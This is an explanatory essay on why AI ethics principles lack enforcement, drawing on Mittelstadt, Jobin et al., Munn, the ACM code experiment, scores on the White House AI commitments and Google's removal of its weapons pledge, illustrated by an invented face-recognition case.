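# Enforcement gaps in AI and tech ethics: why principles need the authority to veto or sanction

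## AI ethics principles and the powers they lack

A statement of AI ethics principles is a public document setting out how artificial intelligence, or the people who build it, should behave. Companies, governments and professional societies all issue them. Most of the principles are short. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) quotes one from the lists of large technology companies: "AI systems should treat all people fairly." Such a principle is general and specifies neither a penalty for a breach nor anyone to enforce it. Organisations published dozens of these statements in the second half of the 2010s, and critics soon began to point out the enforcement gap, the difference between what a principle requires and what anyone has the power to enforce.

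An invented case illustrates the gap. A company that makes camera software promises, in the AI principles on its website, not to build tools for unfair surveillance. A police force offers to buy a system that would match faces in a railway station crowd against a watch list, and the company tells a team to ship it in six weeks. One engineer concludes that the promise rules the product out, but her manager thinks the word "unfair" is vague enough to allow it. Who could stop the release? If it goes ahead and the police arrest the wrong people, who could penalise anybody for it?

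### How the principles multiplied

The statements appeared alongside a run of scandals. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, lists both in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). In March 2018 the public learned that a political marketing firm had obtained the private data of more than 50 million Facebook users, and that Google had a Pentagon contract for computer vision software. In May it learned that Amazon was selling face recognition to police departments. Microsoft had published its ethical principles for AI that January. Facebook announced a commitment to ethical AI in May, and Google published its "responsible practices" in June. Green cites an analysis of 36 prominent statements that shows a surge from 2 in 2014 to 16 in 2018.

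Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), three researchers at ETH Zurich, made the fullest early count of AI ethics documents. They searched existing lists of links and Google, and followed citations between documents, until 23 April 2019. They kept a document if an institution had issued it, its title or description referred to AI, and it expressed a moral preference for some course of action. This left 84 documents, 88% of them from after 2016. Private companies wrote 19, government agencies 18, intergovernmental or supranational bodies 8, and professional associations and scientific societies 7. The 84 include a statement from the ACM (Association for Computing Machinery) and two documents from the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), large societies to which many computing professionals belong.

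The count of 84 documents is a minimum, because the search covered only English, German, French, Italian and Greek. It found nothing from China, although Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, included the Beijing AI Principles when he compared 21 major guidelines that year. Twenty of the documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, and no African or South American country was represented in its own right. A later review, summarised by Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann (2022) in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern of authorship, with governments and private corporations together writing 48% of the documents, in about equal shares.

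Who the documents address matters as much as who wrote them. In 24 of the 84, the issuer addressed its own members or employees, or others within its sphere of activity. The camera company's web page would belong to this group. The company wrote the line about surveillance, its staff are supposed to follow it, and unless someone arranges otherwise, the company also decides whether they have.

Jobin and colleagues grouped the principles they found under eleven headings. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and non-maleficence (the duty not to cause harm) in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them. Issuers also interpreted the same principles differently. Some used "justice" to mean removing bias from data, while others meant a right to appeal against an automated decision. Some used "freedom" to mean users' control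 over their data, and at least one meant freedom from surveillance.

The engineer and her manager could each find support in that literature. If fairness means equal error rates, the team can test the matching software on a wider range of faces and ship it. But testing can't make the software fair if fairness includes freedom from surveillance. Hagendorff noticed that guidelines leaned towards the first reading. Accountability, privacy and fairness each featured in 17 of the 21 he reviewed, and these were the topics for which engineers had technical fixes or could hope to build them.

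Jobin and colleagues also noted that the documents did not make clear which principle should take priority when two conflict, or "who should enforce ethical oversight on AI".

### The model from medicine

Many statements of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Luciano Floridi and colleagues drew this comparison in 2018, and Mittelstadt (2019) takes it up in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*.

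Principlism, the approach based on those four principles, grew out of abuses in research. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, American researchers withheld treatment from Black men to observe the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created a national commission. Its Belmont Report named three principles for research on human beings: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which set out all four. Autonomy means that a competent patient may refuse an operation the doctor recommends. Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good, non-maleficence is the duty not to do harm, and justice concerns who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens.

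None of the four principles automatically outranks the others. Users of the method first make a principle specific to the situation, so that "respect autonomy" might become a rule about what a patient must hear before signing a consent form. They then weigh it against competing considerations. The method appeals to hospital committees because members who would never agree on a moral theory can often agree on these principles. K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, the critics who gave principlism its name, saw the lack of a single moral theory as a defect. They argued that the principles come from rival theories and that the method gives no way to choose between two principles when they conflict.

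In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI settled on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people should be able to understand how a system reaches its decisions). The first three are medical principles under slightly different names. The match is weaker in the larger sample of 84 documents. Justice and non-maleficence were common, but beneficence appeared in only 41 documents and autonomy in 34, and the most common principle, transparency, is not one of the four medical principles. The documents share a vocabulary, but "convergence" somewhat overstates how much they agree.

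Still, borrowing principles from medicine gave AI ethics some of medicine's credibility. Mittelstadt argues that this credibility was unearned, because medicine backs its principles with duties and penalties that AI development lacks. The team at the camera company has a deadline and four or five admirable principles, but no comparable duties or penalties to enforce them.

### What it takes to bind a company

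A veto is the right to stop a project or release before it happens, without anyone else in the organisation being able to override the decision. If someone at the camera company vetoes the system, it never goes live and no passenger appears on a screen in a police control room.

A sanction is a penalty after a breach, such as a fine, a suspension or the loss of a licence to practise. It comes too late for people the police have already arrested by mistake, but it can protect others from later breaches. It can also prevent the first breach if the manager expects the penalty and holds back because of it. That depends on how likely the breach is to be discovered and how severe the penalty is.

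Sanctions also need more precisely worded principles than vetoes do. A person with a veto can act on a suspicion that the station system will go wrong, but a tribunal that wants to fine the company or suspend the manager has to show that they broke a rule, and a breach of a rule against "unfair surveillance" is hard to prove. Vague wording weakens vetoes less, though it can give a timid veto-holder an excuse not to act.

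Much AI oversight comes without the power to veto or sanction. An advisory board can make recommendations, but the company is free to ignore them. Suppose the camera company has an advisory board of outside professors, and the board writes a memo against the station contract. The head of product can still ship on schedule without breaking any procedure. The memo might persuade the head of product or frighten the lawyers, but it has an effect only if they choose to act on it.

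Publicity and market pressure are stronger and less predictable. The engineer might leak the memo, a newspaper might run it, and the police force might cancel the order. The product would then stop because a customer backed out, and the company could offer the same software the following year to a buyer that attracts less attention. Companies do take this risk seriously. Green notes that Alphabet and Microsoft have both warned, in filings with the US securities regulator, that products people consider unethical could damage their reputations and finances. But the pressure can fade. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, after its employees objected, and then wrote its AI principles. Several years later, Green reports, it was aggressively pursuing new Defense Department contracts. Mittelstadt explains that reputational risk has force only while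 the public remembers, and Hagendorff also considers loss of reputation a weak threat.

The camera company's chief executive can stop the product with an email, and the company can punish people by dismissing them. But nobody whose job is to uphold the principles has a veto, and there is no penalty for those who break them. The company can easily use its existing powers against an engineer who objects. Green writes that when engineers protest against a project, they usually resign or the company replaces them, and the project continues.

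Green argued in 2021 that, across the field, company ethics boards and principles lack the authority to veto projects, and the ACM and the IEEE lack the power to impose meaningful penalties on their members.

### The charge of ethics washing

Some critics go further and call the weakness deliberate. Ethics washing means using ethics statements or boards to look responsible, or to put off regulation, without changing conduct. The term was in use by 2018, when Ben Wagner put it in the title of a book chapter that Jobin and colleagues cite. Two people who had seen the process from inside brought it to a wider public the next year.

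Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was a member of the European Commission's expert group. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that the group asked him and a colleague from the retailer Zalando to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Their list included the automated identification of people by face recognition. Industry representatives pushed to remove the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable" appeared in the final guidelines, which carried no legal consequences for anyone who ignored them. Of the group's 52 members, 26 came from companies or their lobby associations, and four were experts in ethics. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, Metzinger described ethics debates as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy", though he also called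 the guidelines the best in the world on their subject. The European Union adopted a binding AI Act in 2024, so the guidelines did not prevent legislation there, but it is harder to establish whether they delayed it.

The other was Ochigame, whose account concerns American companies. Ochigame distinguishes three outcomes for a controversial technology: voluntary principles only, mild laws that require technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Ochigame argues that industry supports the first two and fights the third, and that talk of "ethical AI" helps it do so. The main example is face recognition. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed bans, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for a lighter law built around tests for bias. The manager at the camera company, who would like to test the software for bias and then ship it, is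 closest to the second outcome.

Ochigame's evidence about motive is mixed. Joichi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, complained in private that the Partnership on AI, a body founded by five large technology companies, watered down the lab's objections to algorithms in pretrial detention. But he also believed that Mustafa Suleyman, the partnership's founding co-chair, had wanted something more substantial, and that the group was "just taking the trajectory that these things take", which sounds more like gradual change than a deliberate plan. Green records that some readers thought Ochigame had oversimplified, while the scholar Safiya Noble fully endorsed the article.

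Hagendorff argues that ethics has no means of enforcing its own claims, and that this is part of its appeal to companies, because each new set of guidelines suggests to legislators that the industry can govern itself. This version of the charge seems more robust because it holds even if everyone who wrote the principles was sincere. A well-meant line on the website gives the engineer no more power to stop the station contract than an insincere one.

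In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2022) uses "ethics bashing" for the opposite error, which is dismissing moral philosophy because companies have abused the word "ethics". She argues that philosophy is one of the tools for judging whether self-regulation or law is the better policy.

The vocabulary has since shifted from ethics to safety. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles published on OpenAI's website up to July 2025 and found a form of the word "ethics" in 16 of them. In 2024 it occurred 7 times, while "safe" and "safety" occurred 687 times. They connect this with ethics washing, but a word count cannot show whether the company's safety rules bind it any more tightly than ethical principles would have.

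On 30 October 2026 Pope Leo XIV told AI researchers at the Vatican that the "most urgent" challenge was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (2026). The camera company poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Even if someone there had held a veto over the station contract, or an outside body could have fined the company or taken away the manager's right to practise, we don't know whether they would have used that power, or whether the company would then have kept to the line on its website.

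## Why principles without authority give no guarantee

Critics of AI principles keep returning to an argument that Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, made in 2019. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The four principles of medical ethics have influenced how doctors and hospitals behave.
2. They had that influence because medicine supports them with a shared aim, a long history, working methods and penalties.
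3. AI development lacks these supports.
4. Agreement on similar principles is therefore unlikely to have a similar effect on AI.

The claim about what made the principles work in medicine is hard to test because medicine has not tried them without the supports. Mittelstadt also acknowledges that principlism has had only qualified success there. He concludes that a principled approach to AI "may not enjoy success comparable" to medicine's, which is more cautious than the "cannot guarantee" in his title.

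He names four differences between medicine and AI development. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a fiduciary duty (a legal duty to put that person's interests first), while a company's developers answer first to its shareholders. Courts and medical boards can penalise negligent doctors and even revoke their licences, while AI developers face few comparable penalties outside areas such as data protection. Doctors have also learned what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history. Finally, medicine's methods for turning a principle into a decision about a particular patient have been tested.

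### What medicine learned from its history

The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847. It covered only professional conduct and took a paternalistic view, in which the doctor's job was to maximise benefit and minimise harm to the patient. Respect for the patient's own choices came much later, and terrible failures prompted some of the largest changes. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report followed the Tuskegee study. The association's present code is long and gives detailed opinions on a wide range of treatments and technologies. Such standards are valuable because they give a committee judging a doctor's conduct something definite to compare it with, though Mittelstadt doesn't claim they have ended medical negligence.

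Software has no equivalent. Mittelstadt describes the ACM and IEEE codes as short, theoretical and lacking in specific norms of behaviour. AI developers come from several disciplines, each with its own habits and obligations, and they get less feedback than doctors. A surgeon usually finds out when an operation goes badly. The engineer at the camera company may never visit the railway station, and a passenger the police stop by mistake may never learn that software picked him out. If he does complain, the mistake could have come from the training data, the matching threshold, the watch list or the officer who trusted the alert. Mittelstadt cites research suggesting that professionals behave worse when they are further from the people they might harm.

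This difference could shrink over time, because AI developers will have their own scandals and may learn from them, as doctors did. But the station contract is due in six weeks, and doctors took more than a century after their 1847 code to recognize the patient's right to refuse.

### How "fairness" hides a disagreement

Doctors rarely reason directly from the four principles when treating patients. They follow hospital policies and precedents that committees have worked out over years, and the principles inform these only indirectly. On methods, Mittelstadt argues that AI developers have to do this work themselves, and that agreeing on a principle helps less than it seems to. Two companies can both endorse fairness and then write incompatible software requirements, because each step from principle to requirement involves a choice that needs its own justification.

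Philosophers call fairness an "essentially contested concept", meaning that people can sincerely and rationally disagree about it. About a week after the paper came out, Mittelstadt said in a talk that if he asked the room whether AI should treat people fairly, nearly everyone would raise a hand, though each might have a different idea of what that meant.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose 10,000 passengers from each of two ethnic groups pass the station's cameras in a week. The watch list includes 100 of the passengers in group A and 20 in group B. In both groups the software spots 90% of the people on the list and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, so the manager can truthfully report equal error rates.

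In group A, the software flags 90 people correctly and 99 wrongly, so an alert is right about 48% of the time. In group B, it flags 18 correctly and about 100 wrongly, so an alert is right only about 15% of the time. A police officer who treats every alert alike will be wrong far more often about the people he stops from group B. The team could set a stricter threshold for group B until its alerts were equally reliable, but then the two groups' error rates would differ. No setting can equalize both reliability and error rates as long as the groups' shares of the watch list differ and the software raises false alarms. Neither kind of equality would satisfy the engineer, who thinks it is unfair to scan the whole crowd at all.

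The guidelines of the period gave the team little help with such a choice. Hagendorff compared 21 of them and found that almost all suggested technical solutions existed for many of the problems they described, but only two contained any technical explanation.

Wilfley and colleagues list risk management, evaluation benchmarks, incident reporting and model governance among the ways AI developers now try to put their commitments into practice. Mittelstadt's premise about methods is therefore weaker than it was in 2019, but it still has some force. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) attributes the remaining gap between principles and practice to frameworks that rarely give operational detail on preparing data, aligning models or monitoring them after release. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) reports that software practitioners generally know the principles but have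 trouble applying them.

Researchers have similar trouble when they try to measure what developers do. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) sorts the ethically relevant instructions that developers write for coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) under Australia's AI Ethics Principles. Because the boundaries between fairness, accountability and human-centred values were unclear, the researchers assigned each instruction to the most specific principle it put into practice. They also point out that some constraints are written in code, such as a setting that blocks a destructive command. Such a setting works without anyone interpreting a principle, although someone first had to decide which commands to block.

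### What a signature costs

Even if the camera company settles all of this and agrees with the engineer about what its promise means, it still has to want to keep the promise.

Mittelstadt observes that signing a code without clear and enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing" and can bring an immediate gain in trust and reputation. If so, outsiders learn very little about a company's conduct from its signature. Imagine ten camera companies, of which five intend to keep the code's promises and five don't. Signing has no downside and looks good, so all ten sign, and a customer who picks a signatory has only an even chance of getting a sincere one. If a breach could bring a heavy fine, some of the insincere five wouldn't sign, and customers would have more reason to trust those that did. "Nothing" is a slight exaggeration, since employees and journalists can quote the promise back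 at the company, but this is a weak deterrent for a company that expects the embarrassment to pass.

A simple inequality shows what a penalty adds. It is only an illustration, and it assumes a company that cares about nothing except money. Such a company keeps a principle only if

c < p × F + R

Here c is the cost of keeping the principle, p is the chance that someone catches and penalises the company for breaking it, F is the size of the penalty, and R is the loss the company expects from damage to its reputation.

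Suppose the station contract would bring in $2 million of profit (c), and the company expects bad publicity to cost it $0.5 million on average. An outside body has a 40% chance of discovering the breach. Because "unfair surveillance" is vague, the body then has only a 50% chance of proving the breach, which makes p 20%. A precise rule, such as "no face matching in public places", would make proof almost certain and raise p to about 40%.

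| Rule and fine | p × F | R | Total | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague rule, no fine | $0 | $0.5m | $0.5m | Ships |
| Vague rule, $5m fine | $1m | $0.5m | $1.5m | Ships |
| Vague rule, $10m fine | $2m | $0.5m | $2.5m | Drops the contract |
| Precise rule, $5m fine | $2m | $0.5m | $2.5m | Drops the contract |

When the fine is zero, p × F is zero however likely detection is, so even an inspector in every office would matter only through publicity. The company in the top row still keeps any principle that costs less than $0.5 million, which might include testing for bias or publishing a description of the software. A company that faces no penalty can therefore have a respectable record on cheap principles and still break the expensive one.

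The table also shows that raising either the fine or the chance of imposing it can achieve the same result. *Law, public enforcement of* (2008), in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, explains that an enforcer can save money by lowering the probability of detection and still deter as much by raising the fine. A rare but ruinous fine deters people who dislike risk more than its average cost would suggest, so the inequality, which counts only averages, understates its effect on them.

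A company can't pay more than it has, so a start-up with $1 million in the bank risks at most $1 million, however large the penalty. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, lists inability to pay as one of four considerations in choosing between safety regulation and liability, under which injured people sue for the harm done to them. The other three are the chance that nobody sues, the administrative costs, and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk.

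### Why a veto needs the facts first

Shavell's comparison applies roughly to vetoes and sanctions. If a safety officer at the camera company can stop the release, the company's calculation no longer decides the matter, whether the contract is worth $2 million or $20 million, and even if there is no chance of a fine. If the officer does stop it, the software never reaches the station, so nobody has to detect a breach afterwards, and the company's ability to pay for the harm doesn't matter.

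The officer needs to know beforehand how often the software raises a false alarm in a real crowd, in poor light, with half the faces turned away. The officer also needs to know who is on the watch list and what the police will do when they get an alert. The engineer knows the error rates from the laboratory, but the police may not want to discuss the watch list, and the manager, who wants to release the software, probably writes the briefing. The officer has only forecasts, whereas a tribunal hearing the case a year later would have arrest records and complaints.

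An officer with a veto also has more cases to review than a tribunal does. A tribunal can wait until something has gone wrong, but the officer has to examine every release that might do harm, including the many that would have been fine. With too few staff, the officer will either approve releases without proper review or hold up harmless ones. Holding up a harmless release is a hard mistake to see because nobody records the good that a blocked product would have done.

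### What a guarantee requires

A strict guarantee would mean that no organisation that adopted the principles ever broke them. Medicine has never achieved this, even with its boards and courts. If Mittelstadt meant "guarantee" strictly, his title would be true but trivial, because principles backed by penalties would also fail to meet that standard.

He seems to use a more modest standard. He calls it unacceptable that people affected by AI should have to rely on developers' personal convictions, companies' fear for their reputations or public outcry. By that standard, a guarantee is protection that people can count on even when the company would rather not provide it.

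On that reading, authority is necessary almost by definition. If the camera company would rather sell, the passengers can count on the promise only if someone has the power to stop the sale or penalize the company for it. That could be a professional body, a court, a regulator or the safety officer with a veto. The company could still act well on a particular occasion without such authority, because the chief executive might turn the contract down out of distaste for it.

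Authority is not sufficient either. A fine deters nobody if breaches never come to light, and a veto is useless to an officer who learns of a release only after it has happened. Mittelstadt recommends two forms of authority, binding accountability structures and licences for developers of high-risk systems, perhaps starting with police face recognition. He also wants researchers to have access to commercial AI systems to build case studies, and ethicists to question business models as well as the behaviour of individual developers. Without this work, those with authority would have little idea what to require.

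### What principles can do on their own

Some defenders of principles accept nearly all of this but think the critics undervalue principles. Medical schools keep repeating "do no harm", although it is too obvious to teach a student anything and too broad to settle what a doctor should do about assisted dying. The defenders say schools do this because the principle shapes professional culture. Under the same consent rule, a doctor who believes in patient autonomy will check that the patient has understood the operation, while one who still believes that "doctor knows best" will only get the form signed. AI developers who had absorbed a principle of fairness might likewise put more into a bias test than the rule required, and might behave better where no rule applied.

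This is plausible, but the example from medicine can't establish it. Doctors who take consent seriously also know that patients can sue, so it is hard to say how much of the change in medical culture came from the principle. The defence also doesn't contradict Mittelstadt, because its proponents want principles to supplement outside rules and agree that principles alone should not govern AI.

Another argument is that principles later become law. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) credits ethics principles with a fundamental role in how European and American regulation was developing and how companies were designing impact assessments. Corrêa and colleagues see a precedent in bioethics, where ethical debates have gradually shaped legislation. For instance, knowingly creating a human clone is now illegal in most places. Mittelstadt accepts that statements of principle help focus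 public debate, but he shares the worry that they delay regulation. The same document could do both. A primer on AI and human rights, *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), finds a strong case for combining voluntary approaches with mandatory ones. For the passengers at the station, a principle that becomes law in five years is better than one that never does, but the cameras will have been running for most of that time.

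Conscience and reputation sometimes lead companies to follow their principles even when no one has the authority to enforce them. In the inequality, a large enough R outweighs the profit from the contract, and managers with scruples will have a further reason to turn the contract down, which the formula leaves out. Mittelstadt finds "some cause for hope" in the protests by Google's employees. But the influence of conscience depends on who takes part in the decision. If the engineer takes another job in the fifth week, the passengers lose whatever protection her objections gave them.

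The strongest objection to giving anyone this authority is that enforcing vague principles would be arbitrary. Suppose a tribunal suspends the manager for "unfair surveillance" when half the industry would have read the phrase as he did. He could fairly complain that nobody had told him the rule. Part of the answer is that professions and courts routinely apply broad standards. A doctor's "standard of care" is imprecise, but it becomes clearer as boards and judges decide cases. The first person judged under a standard, however, has no earlier decisions to rely on. A fairer method is to require the company to choose a definition of fairness, publish it and record how it tested the software against it. An inspector can check whether the company skipped a step or departed from what it published, and it can be penalised if it did. The drawback is that the company will probably choose the definition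 that costs it least.

### Munn's harsher verdict

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, goes well beyond Mittelstadt and calls AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because terms such as "sustainability" can cover almost anything, including oil and gas companies' use of AI. They are isolated because the industry has a poor ethical culture and recruits from degree courses that barely teach ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. Munn concludes that the principles are dangerous as well as useless, since the money and expertise spent on them could have gone into something that worked. Similar criticism has continued since the first wave of guidelines. *The Sense and Nonsense of AI Ethics* (O'Hara, 2026) calls the field a "growing cottage industry" and remarks that "there is no legal demand to be ethical".

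Critics of Munn's article reply that it picks out the weakest guidelines. Some others are far more specific, including one set with more than 70 requirements. Its passage on trade-offs explains that accuracy may matter more than explainability in health care, while explainability is much more important in policing. The camera company's team could apply that guidance. The critics also say that many guidelines have for years included Munn's proposed alternatives, among them transparency, auditing and consulting the people affected. Bietti's complaint about ethics bashing seems a fair response to Munn's title, which condemns a whole field of study for the faults of its guidelines.

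The charge of wasted effort is the weakest part of the article. Munn gives no figures for what organisations have spent on principles and no evidence that the money would otherwise have gone to better work. One alternative Munn recommends is a system for auditing AI throughout its development, but this requires an organisation to have principles, because developers check how well their work matches them.

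There is less disagreement about toothlessness than the tone of the debate suggests. Rességuier and Rodrigues (2020), in *AI ethics should not remain toothless!*, maintain that ethics has powerful teeth of its own and that problems begin when people use it as a substitute for law. Munn wants accountability backed by lawsuits, fines or bans. Munn's critics concede that guidelines can't enforce themselves, and look for outside ways to enforce them. They point to the CE mark, which a manufacturer uses to declare that a product meets European standards, and suggest that AI companies could make legally binding declarations that they have followed specific guidelines, and be liable if the declarations were false. If the camera company put such a declaration in its contract with the police, F would no longer be zero, although someone would still have to discover that the declaration was false and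 be willing to take the company to court.

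## What studies show about codes and company pledges

The ACM describes its code of ethics as "intended to serve as a basis for ethical decision making". If the code works that way, developers who have just read it should decide some things differently from developers who haven't. Nobody seems to have tested this before McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*

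### An experiment with the ACM code

The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it was based on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 brief dilemmas and, for each, chose one of two actions or answered "unsure".

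Seven of the dilemmas came from developers' questions on an online forum or from a recent lawsuit, and four came from an older study of business students. In one, a developer with a deadline must decide whether to copy confidential data onto a personal hard drive to work at home. Another resembles the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an inspection.

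Seeing the ACM's code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' decisions on any dilemma. Among professionals, 84% chose to stay late at work instead of copying the data, whether or not they had seen the code. Of the 49 professionals who had seen it, 21 were willing to write the test-cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't. In an NC State news release (2018), Murphy-Hill called an up-to-date code "an admirable thing" for the ACM to have, but said the team could find no effect on decisions.

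The experiment was small, though, and by a rough calculation it could reliably detect an effect only if the code changed the answers of about one professional in four. On the dilemma about a developer's responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% without it chose the first option. That difference could be chance or a real but modest effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured what the ACM's text adds to that general statement.

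The participants saw the code only briefly and said what they would do, with no manager waiting for an answer. The researchers could check whether the students had opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the background page, and excluding the two who had done neither didn't change the results. They didn't track the professionals this way, for privacy reasons. They also didn't include a group whose fictional company punished breaches, so the experiment can't show that an enforced code would have done better.

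McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no effect. No one seems to have directly replicated their study with software developers since.

In the one result that stood out, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow such news may simply care more about ethics, or a memorable case may influence people more than a principle does. The second explanation would fit Mittelstadt's argument that doctors learned from their profession's scandals. But it would not be evidence that ethics works without enforcement, because Volkswagen had paid about $30 billion by then and the students may have remembered that cost.

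### Having a code and enforcing it

A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same question. Researchers convert each result to a common measure, often a correlation (from −1 to 1), and average them, usually giving larger studies more weight. For example, three studies of 50, 200 and 750 employees might find correlations of −0.30, −0.10 and 0 between having a code and behaving unethically. The smallest study has the strongest correlation, but the average weighted by study size is only about −0.04, close to no relationship.

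In 2010 Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño published a meta-analysis of more than 30 years of research on unethical choices at work. They looked at "bad apples" (the individuals), "bad cases" (the moral issue at stake) and "bad barrels" (the organisation, including any code it has). They detected no effect from merely having a code, but employees made fewer unethical choices where organisations enforced one.

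This is probably the best-known evidence that enforcement matters more than wording, but a later study, *Good apples in good barrels*, points out that the finding on enforcement rests on a limited number of studies. It also found that conscientious people respond more to enforcement. If so, enforcement may have the least effect on the people who need it most.

The correlations don't prove that enforcement causes better behaviour, either. A company whose managers care about ethics may both enforce its code and hire careful people, so the hiring could explain the good conduct. When a survey asks the same employees about enforcement and misconduct, those who like their employer may give flattering answers to both questions. Conversely, companies sometimes adopt a code because of a scandal, which would make codes look useless even if they helped. Nearly every large company now has a code, so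 researchers have few companies without one for comparison.

Another meta-analysis, a doctoral dissertation on preventing corporate crime, did find a significant benefit from codes themselves, as well as from enforcement and support from top managers. An unenforced code may therefore sometimes work, but it is safer to conclude that enforcement helps, because both analyses found that it does. Treviño has since looked beyond penalties, arguing with Haidt and Filabi in *Regulating for ethical culture* (2018) that regulators who want to strengthen a company's ethical culture must also assess it.

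### Scoring the White House commitments

Most of this research concerns individual employees, whereas the camera company's promise about surveillance is a corporate commitment. Evidence on such commitments is newer and relies heavily on what companies choose to publish.

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, including testing models before release and protecting them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment, and nobody was responsible for monitoring the companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480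 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%, while Apple scored lowest with 13%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

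The results for single indicators vary far more than the averages suggest:

| What the company had to show | Companies that showed it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Reports its models' capabilities | 16 |
| Reports inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Shares safety information with other companies | 9 |
| Shares safety information with government | 2 |
| Tests for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Empowers its trust and safety team | 2 |
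| Has a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Helps citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models could do, which it also does when advertising them. That fits the earlier inequality, in which a company facing no penalty keeps the principles that cost little and may break the expensive ones. But cost can't explain every score in the table. Helping citizens understand AI needn't be expensive, and eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report security flaws, even though a reward scheme for such reports works only if people know about it.

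The indicator most relevant to authority concerns trust and safety teams. To score the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources, or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection did. They showed that these teams reviewed models before launch and could use a full range of tools to block malicious users, but did not show that the teams could veto a release.

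A company that scored zero on a commitment may still have kept it, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company might have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. A high score can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also do not measure whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but the researchers suspect that the early signers' existing practices were already closer to the commitments.

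### Google deletes a promise

A company can also rewrite a principle it no longer wants to keep. On 4 February 2025, Google removed a section of its AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. According to Computer Weekly's *Google drops pledge not to develop AI weapons*, the list had included weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

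Google gave its reasons in *Responsible AI*, a statement on its blog. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. It argued that democracies should win that competition, and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. In place of the list, Google promised to stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to assess whether the benefits of its work "substantially outweigh potential risks". This promise is softer than the list because Google itself judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

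Amnesty International's *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025) condemned the reversal, but Google doesn't seem to have faced any formal penalty. About fourteen months later, in April 2026, the company agreed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the contract says the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts told her that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

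The old list might not have prevented the contract. Gemini is a general-purpose model, and Google could have argued that injuring people was not its principal purpose. Because Google had deleted the list, it didn't have to make that argument, and critics could accuse it of abandoning a promise but not of violating a current one. Google told Axios that it still believed AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate oversight.

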